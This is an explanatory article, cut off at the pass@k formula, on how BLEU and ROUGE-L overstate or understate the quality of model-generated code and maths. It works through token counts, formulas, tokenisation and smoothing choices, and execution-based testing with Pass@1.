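# Why BLEU and ROUGE-L can overstate language-model quality on code and maths tasks

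## What is being scored, and what it means to overstate

BLEU and ROUGE-L are automatic scores for machine-generated text. An answer scores higher the more words or symbols it shares with a reference answer known to be correct. Researchers devised these scores for translation and summarisation and later applied them to code. They can also be used on worked solutions in mathematics. But in both fields, an answer can share nearly every symbol with the reference and still be wrong.

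### Two small tasks

Suppose someone asks a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) for a Python function that checks whether a person is at least 18. The reference answer is `def is_adult(age): return age >= 18`. BLEU and ROUGE-L are overlap scores, which are computed from the text that the model's answer shares with the reference. The first step is to split each answer into tokens, the words, numbers, operators and punctuation marks that the score counts as units. The reference answer has ten tokens: `def`, `is_adult`, `(`, `age`, `)`, `:`, `return`, `age`, `>=` and `18`. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so `age >=` is a 2-gram and `return age >= 18` is a 4-gram.

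Now suppose the model writes `def is_adult(age): return age > 18`. Nine of its ten tokens appear in the reference, but the function is wrong because it returns `False` for anyone who is exactly 18. It lacks functional correctness, which means doing what the request asked, regardless of style. The usual check is a unit test, which is code that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test with the input 18 exposes this mistake, while tests with 10 and 40 miss it.

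The maths task is to work out how much money Ana has left if she starts with 52 euros and spends 17. The reference answer is "She has 52 − 17 = 35 euros left." A model that makes a borrowing error when subtracting writes "She has 52 − 17 = 45 euros left." Counting the full stop, nine of the ten tokens match again. A final-answer check compares only the end result, 45, with the known result, 35, and marks the answer wrong.

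### Where the two scores came from

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, in 2002 as a cheaper stand-in for human judges of machine translation. It averages the shares of a translation's 1- to 4-grams that also occur in one or more reference translations, and it penalises translations that are too short. Papineni's team found that its scores agreed closely with human judgements of quality, and they tested this across language families and across good and bad translations. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) credit BLEU with letting researchers tune translation systems automatically and with speeding up the whole field.

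Chin-Yew Lin proposed ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to score summaries. "Recall" here means how much of a human-written summary the machine's summary recovers. ROUGE is a family of scores, and ROUGE-L is the one based on the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) note in *Out of the BLEU* that the original papers on these scores all reported high correlations with human judgement, but that a later review found BLEU agreed poorly with human judgement for kinds of text generation other than translation.

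Researchers adopted BLEU for code without first repeating the comparison with human judges. Evtikhiev and Sokolov list thirteen code-generation papers and models from 2016 to 2022, and ten of them report BLEU. They also cite a correlation of only 0.583 between BLEU and human grades on a related task, translating code between programming languages.

*Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (2016) is an early paper that gives practical reasons for using BLEU on code despite its limits. Its system generated program code for trading cards from the cards' text. The strictest measure was the share of outputs identical to the reference, but this did not show how close a failed attempt came, so the researchers added BLEU. They acknowledged that code can be correct without matching the reference, and considered running the code instead. This was hard because some card effects are conditional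 and others are random, such as putting a random card into a player's hand, so simply running the code could not establish whether it was correct.

Running generated code takes work, even where it would show whether the code is correct. In 2020, Ren and colleagues still called n-gram matching the most popular way to evaluate generated code. They objected that execution needs a separate set-up for each programming language, with its own compilers and enough computing power. An overlap score needs only two strings of text. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) likewise describes overlap scores in general as simple, efficient and usable in any language.

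Some researchers still want a graded score. Pass@1, the share of problems for which a single sampled answer passes all the tests, treats each answer as a pass or a fail, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports that this made it hard to interpret early in training. The paper therefore also tracks CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code that also compares syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. It uses CodeBLEU as a smooth indicator of whether training is stable and never to choose a model.

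The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the tests, as the de facto standard for code-generation benchmarks. Researchers also use pass@1 for mathematical reasoning, as in *ModeX* (2026), where passing means giving the right final answer. Overlap scores now mostly appear beside these metrics. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) call BLEU's validity for code debatable and rule out choosing any metric solely because earlier work used it.

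### Why a wrong word matters less in a translation

Someone who reads "the cat sat in the mat" knows what the translator meant and may not even notice the mistake, but a Python interpreter doesn't correct mistakes in code. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, call code "semantically brittle" because swapping two arguments of a function can completely change what a program does, while people can often understand a text with mistakes in it. Moving a group of words within a sentence also often leaves the meaning more or less intact, but Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that the same move will often make code invalid.

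An error in one step of a calculation carries into the steps that depend on it. If Ana divides the remaining money among five friends, the forgotten borrow makes each share 9 euros instead of 7, and the result is wrong even if every later line is correct.

The contrast is one of degree, because a single word can also ruin prose when it carries the fact that the reader wanted. Rudd and colleagues give the example of a request for a summary of the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate answer copies most of the reference's phrasing but has the astronauts landing on Mars. Another gives the facts correctly in different words. They argue that ROUGE would favour the Mars version. BLEU probably suffered less from this problem in translation because most words in a passage matter less than that, and because BLEU is designed to score a whole test set, in which a few disastrous words make little difference.

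In one respect, code can also be changed more freely than prose. Allamanis and colleagues observe that names, formatting and method order have no effect on what a program does. A programmer can rename every variable, changing a large share of the tokens, without changing the program's behaviour. Because some very large changes to the text preserve a program's meaning and some very small ones alter it, a count of shared tokens cannot show whether the meaning has changed.

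### What "overstate" means

An overlap score overstates quality when it gives a wrong answer almost as many points as a right one. Ren and colleagues took a function that should return the mean of an array and changed its last line from `return y` to `return x`, so that it returned the wrong variable. The function still scored 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU. The syntax trees also matched perfectly, so comparing them would not have caught the error either.

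This can happen to a method's whole output. As a baseline, the trading-card researchers used a program that looked up the most similar card it already had for each new card and returned that card's code. On cards from the game Hearthstone, this lookup earned a BLEU of 62.5, compared with 65.6 for the paper's own trained system. *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* also reports that the lookup's output never matched the reference exactly, while the trained system's did 4.5% of the time. A program can be correct without matching exactly, as the researchers had said, but the code for one card will seldom implement what another card's text describes.

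A score can also overstate one model relative to another by ranking the weaker above the stronger. Inflated scores do not always cause this, because if BLEU inflates two models' scores equally, their order stays the same. The order can reverse when the weaker model's mistakes look more like the reference. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a large set of programming problems with tests, reports that BLEU "wrongly suggests GPT-Neo is a worse model". GPT-Neo's BLEU even rose as the problems got harder, while its accuracy fell.

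Finally, a score can overstate progress by rising when correctness has not improved. Suppose an early version of a model answers the age question with `def is_adult(x): return x > 18`, and a later version answers with `def is_adult(age): return age > 18`. The number of tokens shared with the reference rises from seven to nine, but both functions give the wrong answer for an 18-year-old.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) computed BLEU for a large number of programs written by their model Codex. They found that, within individual problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, and concluded that a rise in BLEU may not mean that more programs work. The overlap strongly supports this inference, although they did not track a model whose BLEU rose while its pass rate stayed the same.

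### Two numbers on different scales

Subtracting Pass@1 from BLEU does not measure overstatement, because the two scores are in different units. A Pass@1 of 30% means the model solved 30 of every 100 problems. A BLEU of 30 (some papers write 0.30) is a blend of the shares of matching 1- to 4-grams, and it does not correspond to any number of correct answers. So a BLEU of 30 does not agree with a Pass@1 of 30%, and a BLEU of 70 would not overstate it by 40 points.

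Evtikhiev and Sokolov show the difference with two hypothetical models. They start from a real task, joining the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c' into one. A baseline model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which does not join the strings and miscopies the list, yet it scored 48.09 BLEU. Hypothetical model A always gives answers of roughly this quality, each scoring 50 BLEU. Model B gives a perfect match half the time and an answer scoring zero the other half. Both models score about 50 BLEU overall. If all of B's zero-scoring answers are wrong, A's Pass@1 is 0% and B's is 50%.

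The same BLEU score can mean different things on different datasets. *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings* (2017) compares earlier results on two sets of Python code, where systems scored between 60 and 85 BLEU, with translation between human languages, where reaching 40 is hard. Code in some datasets is very repetitive, so the higher scores don't show that those systems did their job better than the translation systems.

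BLEU scores and test results can be compared without sharing a unit. We can check whether BLEU separates passing answers from failing ones, whether it ranks models in the same order as the tests do, and whether the two measures move together when a model changes.

### The opposite error

Overlap scores can also understate quality by giving a low score to a correct answer that is written differently from the reference. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function identical to the reference except for the name of a local variable. They say a human expert would give it 100, but its BLEU score was far lower, reported as 68.14 in one place in the paper and 75.71 in another. On either figure, this correct function scores about 20 points or more below the function that returned the wrong variable.

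The two small tasks behave in the same way. The table adds a correct but differently worded answer to each.

| Answer | Correct? | Tokens also in the reference | 2-grams also in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def is_adult(age): return age > 18` | No | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| `def is_adult(years): return not years < 18` | Yes | 7 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| She has 52 − 17 = 45 euros left. | No | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
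| Subtracting 17 from 52 leaves 35. | Yes | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 |

For any whole-number age, "not less than 18" and "at least 18" give the same result, so the second function behaves like the reference. Programs that behave alike on every input are semantically equivalent, and so are two statements that each imply the other. Overlap scores compare tokens and do not test for this equivalence, although the user cares about meaning. They can therefore overstate the quality of some answers and understate that of others in the same set. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports on programs that a model had translated from low-level machine instructions back into source code. Programs with a BLEU above 0.9 frequently failed a check of whether they still behaved like the original, and those below 0.7 often passed.

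One remedy is to supply several varied reference answers for each question, as Rudd and colleagues recommend. This reduces understating up to a point, but Chen and colleagues object that the space of programs equivalent to a given solution is large and complex, so no list of references will cover it. Extra references don't reduce overstating and may increase it. BLEU accepts a match with any reference, so adding one can raise a wrong answer's share of matching n-grams but never lower it.

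## How BLEU and ROUGE-L score an answer with one mistake

This line of Python adds up the even numbers in a list: `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 0)`. `x % 2` is the remainder after dividing `x` by 2, so the condition `x % 2 == 0` keeps only the even numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the line returns 6.

That line is the reference answer. One model writes `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)`, which has a 1 in place of the 0, so the code adds up the odd numbers and returns 4. Another model writes `return sum(filter(lambda n: n % 2 == 0, lst))`, which picks out the even numbers with Python's built-in `filter` function and correctly returns 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLEU gives the incorrect answer about 0.87 and the correct one about 0.22. ROUGE-L gives them 0.93 and 0.50.

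### The BLEU formula

For each n-gram length from 1 to 4, BLEU starts with precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A plain count would reward repetition. Every word of "the the the the the the the" occurs in the reference "The cat is on the mat", so its single-word precision would be 7/7. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) therefore clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision drops to 2/7.

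The four clipped precisions, p₁ to p₄, go into a geometric mean (their product, then its fourth root), and a brevity penalty, BP, multiplies the result:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the number of tokens in the answer and r is the number in the reference. If the two are equal, the penalty is exp(0) = 1, which leaves the score unchanged. Without the penalty, a model could get full marks by stopping early. For example, every n-gram in the five tokens `return sum ( x for` appears in the 15-token reference, but the penalty of exp(1 − 15/5) cuts their score from 1 to 0.14.

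Papineni and colleagues chose a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as the n-grams get longer. Scores that used n-grams of up to four words agreed best with judges who read only the English, although limits of three or five words did about as well.

### The ROUGE-L formula

ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts share in order, known as their longest common subsequence, or LCS. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), divides its length by the length of each text in turn, then combines the two fractions:

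Recall R = LCS / r

Precision P = LCS / c

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula becomes the F1 score, which simplifies to 2 × LCS / (r + c). The summarisation contests for which Lin built ROUGE used a very large β, so that only recall mattered. With that setting, wrong code can get full marks. Adding `+ 1` to the end of the reference line makes every result wrong by one, but all 15 reference tokens are still there in order, so recall is 1, while F1 is 30/32, or 0.94.

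Lin uses the reference "police killed the gunman" to show how ROUGE-L handles word order. The answer "police kill the gunman" scores 3/4, and "the gunman kill police", which reverses the meaning, scores 2/4. This ranking is right because changing the verb's tense alters the meaning less than swapping attacker and victim. But in the even-numbers line, replacing one token, as in the first answer, reverses the result and lowers the score by only 1/15.

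### Counting the matches

The reference has 15 tokens: `return`, `sum`, `(`, `x`, `for`, `x`, `in`, `lst`, `if`, `x`, `%`, `2`, `==`, `0` and `)`. The wrong-digit answer also has 15, and the `filter` answer has 17.

| | Wrong-digit answer | Correct `filter` answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 14 of 15 | 9 of 17 |
| Matching 2-grams | 12 of 14 | 5 of 16 |
| Matching 3-grams | 11 of 13 | 3 of 15 |
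| Matching 4-grams | 10 of 12 | 1 of 14 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| **BLEU** | **0.867** | **0.220** |
| Longest common subsequence | 14 | 8 |
| Recall | 14/15 | 8/15 |
| Precision | 14/15 | 8/17 |
| **ROUGE-L (F1)** | **0.933** | **0.500** |

The wrong digit is the next-to-last token, so it belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, two 3-grams and two 4-grams. Only these seven n-grams fail to match. The product of the four precisions is 0.564, and its fourth root is 0.867.

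The `filter` answer shares nine tokens with the reference: `return`, `sum`, `(`, `%`, `2`, `==`, `0`, `lst` and `)`. It has two opening and two closing brackets, but clipping counts only one of each. The matching 2-grams are `return sum`, `sum (`, `% 2`, `2 ==` and `== 0`. The matching 3-grams are `return sum (`, `% 2 ==` and `2 == 0`, and the only matching 4-gram is `% 2 == 0`. The product of the four n-gram precisions is 0.00236, and its fourth root is 0.220. ROUGE-L counts eight tokens where BLEU counts nine, because `lst` comes before the test for evenness in the reference and after it in the answer.

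A correct answer can score much lower even when it takes the same approach as the reference. Suppose a model copies the reference but calls the variable `n` throughout instead of `x`. This changes three of the 15 tokens, which are far enough apart to break most of the longer n-grams. The answer matches 12 of 15 unigrams, 8 of 14 bigrams, 5 of 13 trigrams and 2 of 12 4-grams. Its BLEU score is 0.41 and its ROUGE-L score is 0.80, both lower than those of the wrong-digit answer.

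### Longer answers lose less for the same mistake

One wrong token lowers ROUGE-L less in a longer answer. Suppose an answer of L tokens matches the reference except for one substituted token. Its longest common subsequence with the reference has L − 1 tokens and both texts have L, so ROUGE-L is (L − 1)/L.

For BLEU, assume that all the tokens in the reference are different and that the mistake is at least three tokens from either end. The wrong token then belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. An answer of L tokens has L 1-grams, L − 1 2-grams, L − 2 3-grams and L − 3 4-grams, so the precisions are:

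p₁ = (L − 1)/L

p₂ = (L − 3)/(L − 1)

p₃ = (L − 5)/(L − 2)

p₄ = (L − 7)/(L − 3)

Two of the terms cancel in the product, which leaves

BLEU = [(L − 5)(L − 7) / (L(L − 2))]^(1/4)

For long answers this is close to 1 − 2.5/L, because the mistake spoils 2.5 n-grams on average across the four n-gram lengths. The same mistake therefore lowers BLEU about two and a half times as much as ROUGE-L, but both reductions shrink towards zero as L grows. If the reference repeats tokens, as code usually does, the formula gives the lowest possible BLEU, because an altered n-gram may match elsewhere in the reference.

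In short answers, the BLEU score depends on where the mistake is. In a 15-token line of distinct tokens, a wrong token in the middle gives a BLEU of 0.80 and a wrong final token gives 0.93. The wrong digit in the even-numbers example was near the end, so it lowered the score less than a mistake in the middle would have.

### The chance of an answer with no mistakes

A longer answer also has more tokens that could be wrong. If a model gets each token wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that all L tokens are right is (1 − e)^L. The table shows this probability for e = 1%, next to the scores for a single substitution.

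| Tokens in the answer | ROUGE-L, one substitution | BLEU, one substitution | Chance of no mistakes at e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.858 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 5% |

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same formula to explain earlier reports of "emergent abilities", which seem to be missing from small language models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. They proposed that the jump often comes from the metric. If the chance p of getting a token right rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on answers of L tokens, roughly p^L, stays near zero across many model sizes and then rises sharply. The number of wrong tokens, roughly L(1 − p), falls smoothly over the same range.

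They tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the result was four or five digits long. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right result. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the results got longer, consistent with p^L.

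The same reasoning gives an estimate for BLEU. An n-gram matches only if all n of its tokens are right, which has probability (1 − e)^n. The geometric mean of these probabilities over n = 1 to 4 is (1 − e)^2.5, which doesn't depend on the length of the answer. With a 1% error rate, BLEU over a large test set should be about 0.975 whether the answers have 20 tokens or 300, while the share of answers with no mistakes falls from 82% at 20 tokens to 5% at 300.

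BLEU can also change very little when a model improves a lot. If a model's error rate falls from 1% to about 0.23% per token, the share of its 300-token answers without a mistake rises from 5% to 50%, but its BLEU score only rises from 0.975 to 0.994.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to disagree with this in one respect. They call BLEU "a sharp metric", like accuracy, and say the same of ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences. In their simulations, raising the error rate slightly, for example from 5% to 10%, made the scores fall sharply. By the estimate above, that change lowers BLEU from 0.88 to 0.77, while the chance of a flawless 20-token answer falls from 36% to 12%. BLEU therefore penalises errors more than a plain count of wrong tokens does, but far less than a check of the whole answer. Their simulations also used targets of only 8 to 20 tokens, and the BLEU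 score of a single short answer can drop to zero if none of its 4-grams match.

Other researchers dispute the explanation of emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already examined three tasks on which performance jumped under BLEU and ROUGE as well as under exact matching. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth score can improve when nothing useful has changed. It gives the example of two models that each assign fixed probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice test, whatever the question. One can have half the error of the other on a continuous score, although neither has learned to connect questions with answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises edit distance for treating a wrong leading digit as a small error. These objections concern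 whether abilities really appear suddenly. They don't challenge the calculation of how answer length affects scores, and the last two are also good reasons to distrust partial credit.

### Mistakes that cluster and mistakes that do no harm

The formula (1 − e)^L assumes that mistakes are independent, that the error rate is constant and that any mistake ruins the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent and call a constant error rate "empirically false". Their measurements support the formula as an approximation for arithmetic results of up to five tokens, which is far shorter than a 300-token program.

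The prediction can be wrong simply because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of the problems in a test set and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 50% of its 300-token answers have no mistakes, while the formula predicts 5%. BLEU is about 0.975 whether the errors are spread evenly across the problems or confined to half of them, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the score.

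Mistakes also tend to cluster within an answer. A model that picks the wrong approach in one line will probably write several more wrong tokens to carry it out. If mistakes come in runs of five, an average error rate of 1% means only one run per 500 tokens, and the chance of a flawless 100-token answer rises from 37% to 82%. Because neighbouring mistakes spoil many of the same n-grams, BLEU rises too, but only to about 0.987. In both examples the formula makes the model look worse than it is.

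Not every departure from the reference makes an answer wrong. Renaming `x` changed three tokens but left the code correct, and in a worked maths solution a later line may correct an earlier slip. If 1% of tokens depart from the reference and only a quarter of those departures matter, 47% of 300-token answers are correct, compared with 5% if they all matter. Harmless departures still lower BLEU, which pushes the score towards understating quality.

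So (1 − e)^L isn't a reliable way to predict a pass rate from a BLEU score. The difference in how length affects overlap scores and pass rates is more reliable than the exact percentages. Overlap scores average over tokens, so correct tokens make up for wrong ones, whereas a program works only if it has no harmful mistake anywhere.

### Code that unrelated programs share

A program that does a completely different job from the reference can also score well if it is in the same language. For example, a Java loop that adds up a list of numbers might be `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { total += a[i]; }`, and one that prints a counter might be `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { print(i); }`. The first 15 tokens are identical because Java programmers usually write loops this way.

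With the adding loop as the reference, the printing loop shares 18 of its 21 1-grams, 15 of its 20 2-grams, 13 of its 19 3-grams and 12 of its 18 4-grams with the reference. It is two tokens shorter, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 23/21), or 0.91. The printing loop's BLEU score is 0.67, three times that of the correct `filter` answer in the Python example.

*CrystalBLEU* (2022) attributes this problem to the wordy syntax and fixed conventions of programming languages, and proposes a version of BLEU that ignores the n-grams that unrelated programs share. The *CrystalBLEU* code hosted by the GitHub user Devy99 counts every 1- to 4-gram in a large collection of programs, lists the 500 most frequent, and computes BLEU without them. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) explains that the listed n-grams are removed from both the numerator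 and the denominator of each precision, so an answer neither gains nor loses by using them.

In the Java example, every match comes from the loop's opening, the closing bracket or the pair `; }`. If the list covered all of these, the printing loop would have no matches left and score zero. A copy of the adding loop would still get full marks, because its `total += a[i]` would match.

*CrystalBLEU* reports that this method separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than standard BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code. It compares the methods by the ratio of the scores of program pairs with the same meaning to the scores of pairs with different meanings. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write driving scenarios, calls this ratio distinguishability. It says the list works best with 100 to 1,000 entries for Java and C++, and uses 500.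 *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* uses only 50, so CrystalBLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable. Researchers still use the method, as in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), where shared templates could make independent work look copied.

Filtering helps much less when only one token is wrong, and it can even raise the wrong answer's score. The tokens `0` and `1` are probably among the most frequent in any collection of Python code, and perhaps so are pairs such as `== 0`, `== 1`, `0 )` and `1 )`. If the filter removed all of these but none of the longer n-grams around the mistake, the wrong-digit answer would have perfect 1-gram and 2-gram precision, and its score would rise from 0.87 to 0.92.

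All the answers share some text because the task supplies it. For *OPENCLASSGEN*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026) gave models the outline of a Python class, including the method names and their descriptions, and asked for the rest. Any answer that keeps the outline matches that part of the reference, even if the model has solved nothing. CrystalBLEU would not remove all of this overlap, because the names in one class may be rare elsewhere. A simple precaution is to score only the part that the model had to write.

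### Splitting the text into tokens

The counts above treat every operator and bracket as a token, but common ROUGE software doesn't. By default, TorchMetrics replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space, according to its *ROUGE Score* documentation. MMEval has the same default and also converts capitals to lower case. TorchMetrics is designed to imitate Google Research's ROUGE package. The widely used Hugging Face library runs that package's code with its default tokeniser, according to a reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*

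This clean-up is reasonable for summaries, where a missing comma seldom matters, but it deletes much of what matters in a program. If a model changes `==` to `!=` in the even-numbers line, the line adds up the odd numbers instead. After the default clean-up, it is still identical to the reference, so ROUGE-L gives it a perfect 1. The same happens to the function that checks whether someone is at least 18, because `age > 18` and `age >= 18` both become `age 18`. In maths, −5 becomes 5. The clean-up also lowers the score of the correct `filter` answer from 0.50 to 0.40, because it removes the operators and brackets that matched the reference.

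BLEU can also be too low if the software splits text only at spaces. *CFCEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the security of generated code, had to refine its tokeniser because a line without spaces could count as a single token. Splitting the even-numbers reference at spaces gives 12 tokens, including `sum(x` and `0)`. The wrong-digit answer now scores 0.90. Four of the `filter` answer's nine tokens match, but none of its 4-grams do, so its BLEU is exactly zero.

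In sign-language translation, researchers write signs as labels called glosses. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reports that the same answer, scored against the same reference, gets 25.61 out of 100 with the default tokeniser of SacreBLEU, a standard BLEU program, but 10.18 without it. The tokeniser splits off asterisks that are part of some glosses, and BLEU then counts asterisks that appear in both texts as matching words.

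*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), which introduced SacreBLEU, found that differences in settings often changed scores by much more than the gains reported for new methods. It recommends that researchers let the BLEU program split the reference into tokens itself and that they publish their settings. This makes scores comparable, but a tokeniser designed for prose is still unsuitable for code.

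### When one precision is zero

The `filter` answer scored zero under the space-only tokeniser because BLEU multiplies its four precisions, and one of them was zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a three-word answer identical to its reference gets a BLEU of zero, because it contains no 4-grams. In code, `x += 1` would be an example.

Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean is harsh in this way, but expected the problem to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. Researchers who want a score for each answer use smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small positive number. Different smoothing methods give different scores. The `filter` answer gets 0.09 if the software counts the missing 4-gram match as a tenth of a match, and 0.19 if it adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the first. The sign-language score of 10.18 also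 depends on smoothing, because no run of three glosses in that answer matched the reference.

*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) found such differences in research on describing code in words. Earlier papers had used several versions of BLEU under the same name, some smoothed and some not, some calculated for each sentence and some for the whole test set. These versions could give different scores to the same output.

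### One score for a whole test set

BLEU is usually calculated over a whole test set at once, rather than by averaging the scores of individual answers. Papineni and colleagues divide the number of matching n-grams in all the answers by the total number of n-grams in them. They also compute the brevity penalty from the total lengths, so that a few short sentences don't lower the score much. Long answers therefore count for more, and a single mistake lowers a long answer's score less than a short one's.

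In a hypothetical test set of 11 problems, a model writes ten 10-token answers that share no tokens with their references, and one 300-token answer with a single wrong token in the middle. If that token makes the long answer incorrect, none of the 11 answers is correct. The average of the individual BLEU scores, without smoothing, is 0.09. Pooling the counts across all 11 answers gives matches of 299 out of 400 for single tokens, 297 out of 389 for 2-grams, 295 out of 378 for 3-grams and 293 out of 367 for 4-grams, and a BLEU of 0.77.

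Papineni and colleagues warn that BLEU's scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgements. For instance, a translation that says "East Asian economy" matches fewer of the longer n-grams if every reference says "economy of East Asia". They argue that this effect cancels out when researchers compare systems over a large test set, because BLEU treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles.

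This defence applies only partly to code. Differences in naming or layout may cancel out between two models, provided that neither is closer to the style of the references. But BLEU and ROUGE-L deduct little for a wrong operator, which favours every program with a small mistake. A larger test set makes the scores more precise but does not remove this bias.

### Several references

When a task has several references, BLEU, unlike ROUGE-L, lets an answer match one reference in one place and another elsewhere. Suppose the even-numbers task has a second correct reference, `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 != 1)`. The wrong-digit answer ends in `x % 2 == 1`, so its `==` matches the original reference and its `1` now matches the new one. All 15 of its 1-grams and 13 of its 14 2-grams match, and BLEU rises from 0.87 to 0.90 even though the answer is still wrong.

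ROUGE-L compares the answer with each reference separately and keeps the best score, so it doesn't reward this kind of mixing. The wrong-digit answer still scores 0.93. Lin's software also leaves out each reference in turn, finds the best score against the remaining references, and averages these best scores. This makes comparisons between machines and people fairer, since researchers usually have to test a human summary against the other human summaries.

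MMEval, a newer software package, takes the best score across the references by default but can also average the scores. Averaging defeats the purpose of supplying alternative references for code. If the references are the original line and the `filter` version, a model that writes the `filter` version exactly gets 1 under the default and 0.75 under averaging.

More references also generally raise BLEU scores. Papineni and colleagues report that a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. When they used just one of the four references, picked at random for each news story, the systems' ranking didn't change. They concluded that one reference per text can be enough for a large test set, as long as the references don't all come from the same translator.

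## Running the code: unit tests and Pass@1

An execution check runs the model's program against unit tests, so a correct program can pass however it is written, and a single wrong digit can make a program fail.

### From the model's answer to a pass or a fail

Suppose the even-numbers line, `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 0)`, is the body of a function called `sum_even(lst)`. The unit test calls the function with `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and checks that it returns 6.

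The evaluator must first separate the program from the rest of the model's output. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems, by giving it the start of a function and a description and letting it continue. Codex tended to keep writing past the end of the function, so they stopped it when it began a new function, class or comment at the left margin. Chat models usually surround their code with explanation, and a script that extracts the code incorrectly can make a correct program fail the tests.

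The code then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can't damage the computer or send data out. Chen and colleagues also added a firewall that blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

Next, Python parses the file, and a syntax error such as a missing bracket stops the check here. In a compiled language such as Java, the compiler also rejects undefined names and many mismatched types at this point. Python reports these errors only when it runs the line that contains them. If the code parses, the evaluator calls the function with the test's input to catch crashes, then compares the result with the expected one to catch wrong results.

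| Line the model wrote | What happens | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 0` | Syntax error: the last bracket is missing | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| `return sum(x for x in list if x % 2 == 0)` | Crash: `list` is Python's name for the list type, not the input | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| `return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)` | Wrong result: 4 instead of 6 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| `return sum(filter(lambda n: n % 2 == 0, lst))` | Pass | 0.22 | 0.50 |

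The only working program has the lowest overlap scores, and the one that can't even start has the highest.

A program can also run forever, for instance if a loop never moves on to the next item, so the evaluator sets a time limit. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on the APPS programming problems. With 1,000 attempts at each interview-level problem, Codex solved 3.70% of the problems within the limit, and 7.94% when the count included programs that gave no wrong results but ran out of time on some tests. Pass rates with different time limits are therefore hard to compare.

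Finally, the evaluator records a pass if the program passes every test and a fail otherwise, but even this step can go wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments on automatic bug fixing in which some test scripts checked only for weak signs of correct output. In the PHP experiments, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped to judge its own tests. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the result and log of every test, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a pass.

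Ren and colleagues objected in 2020 that running code needs a separate set-up for each programming language. Language models can now do part of that work. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) used one list of tests for 17 languages and had a model write the code that runs the list in each of them.

### The pass@k formula

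A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c answers that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

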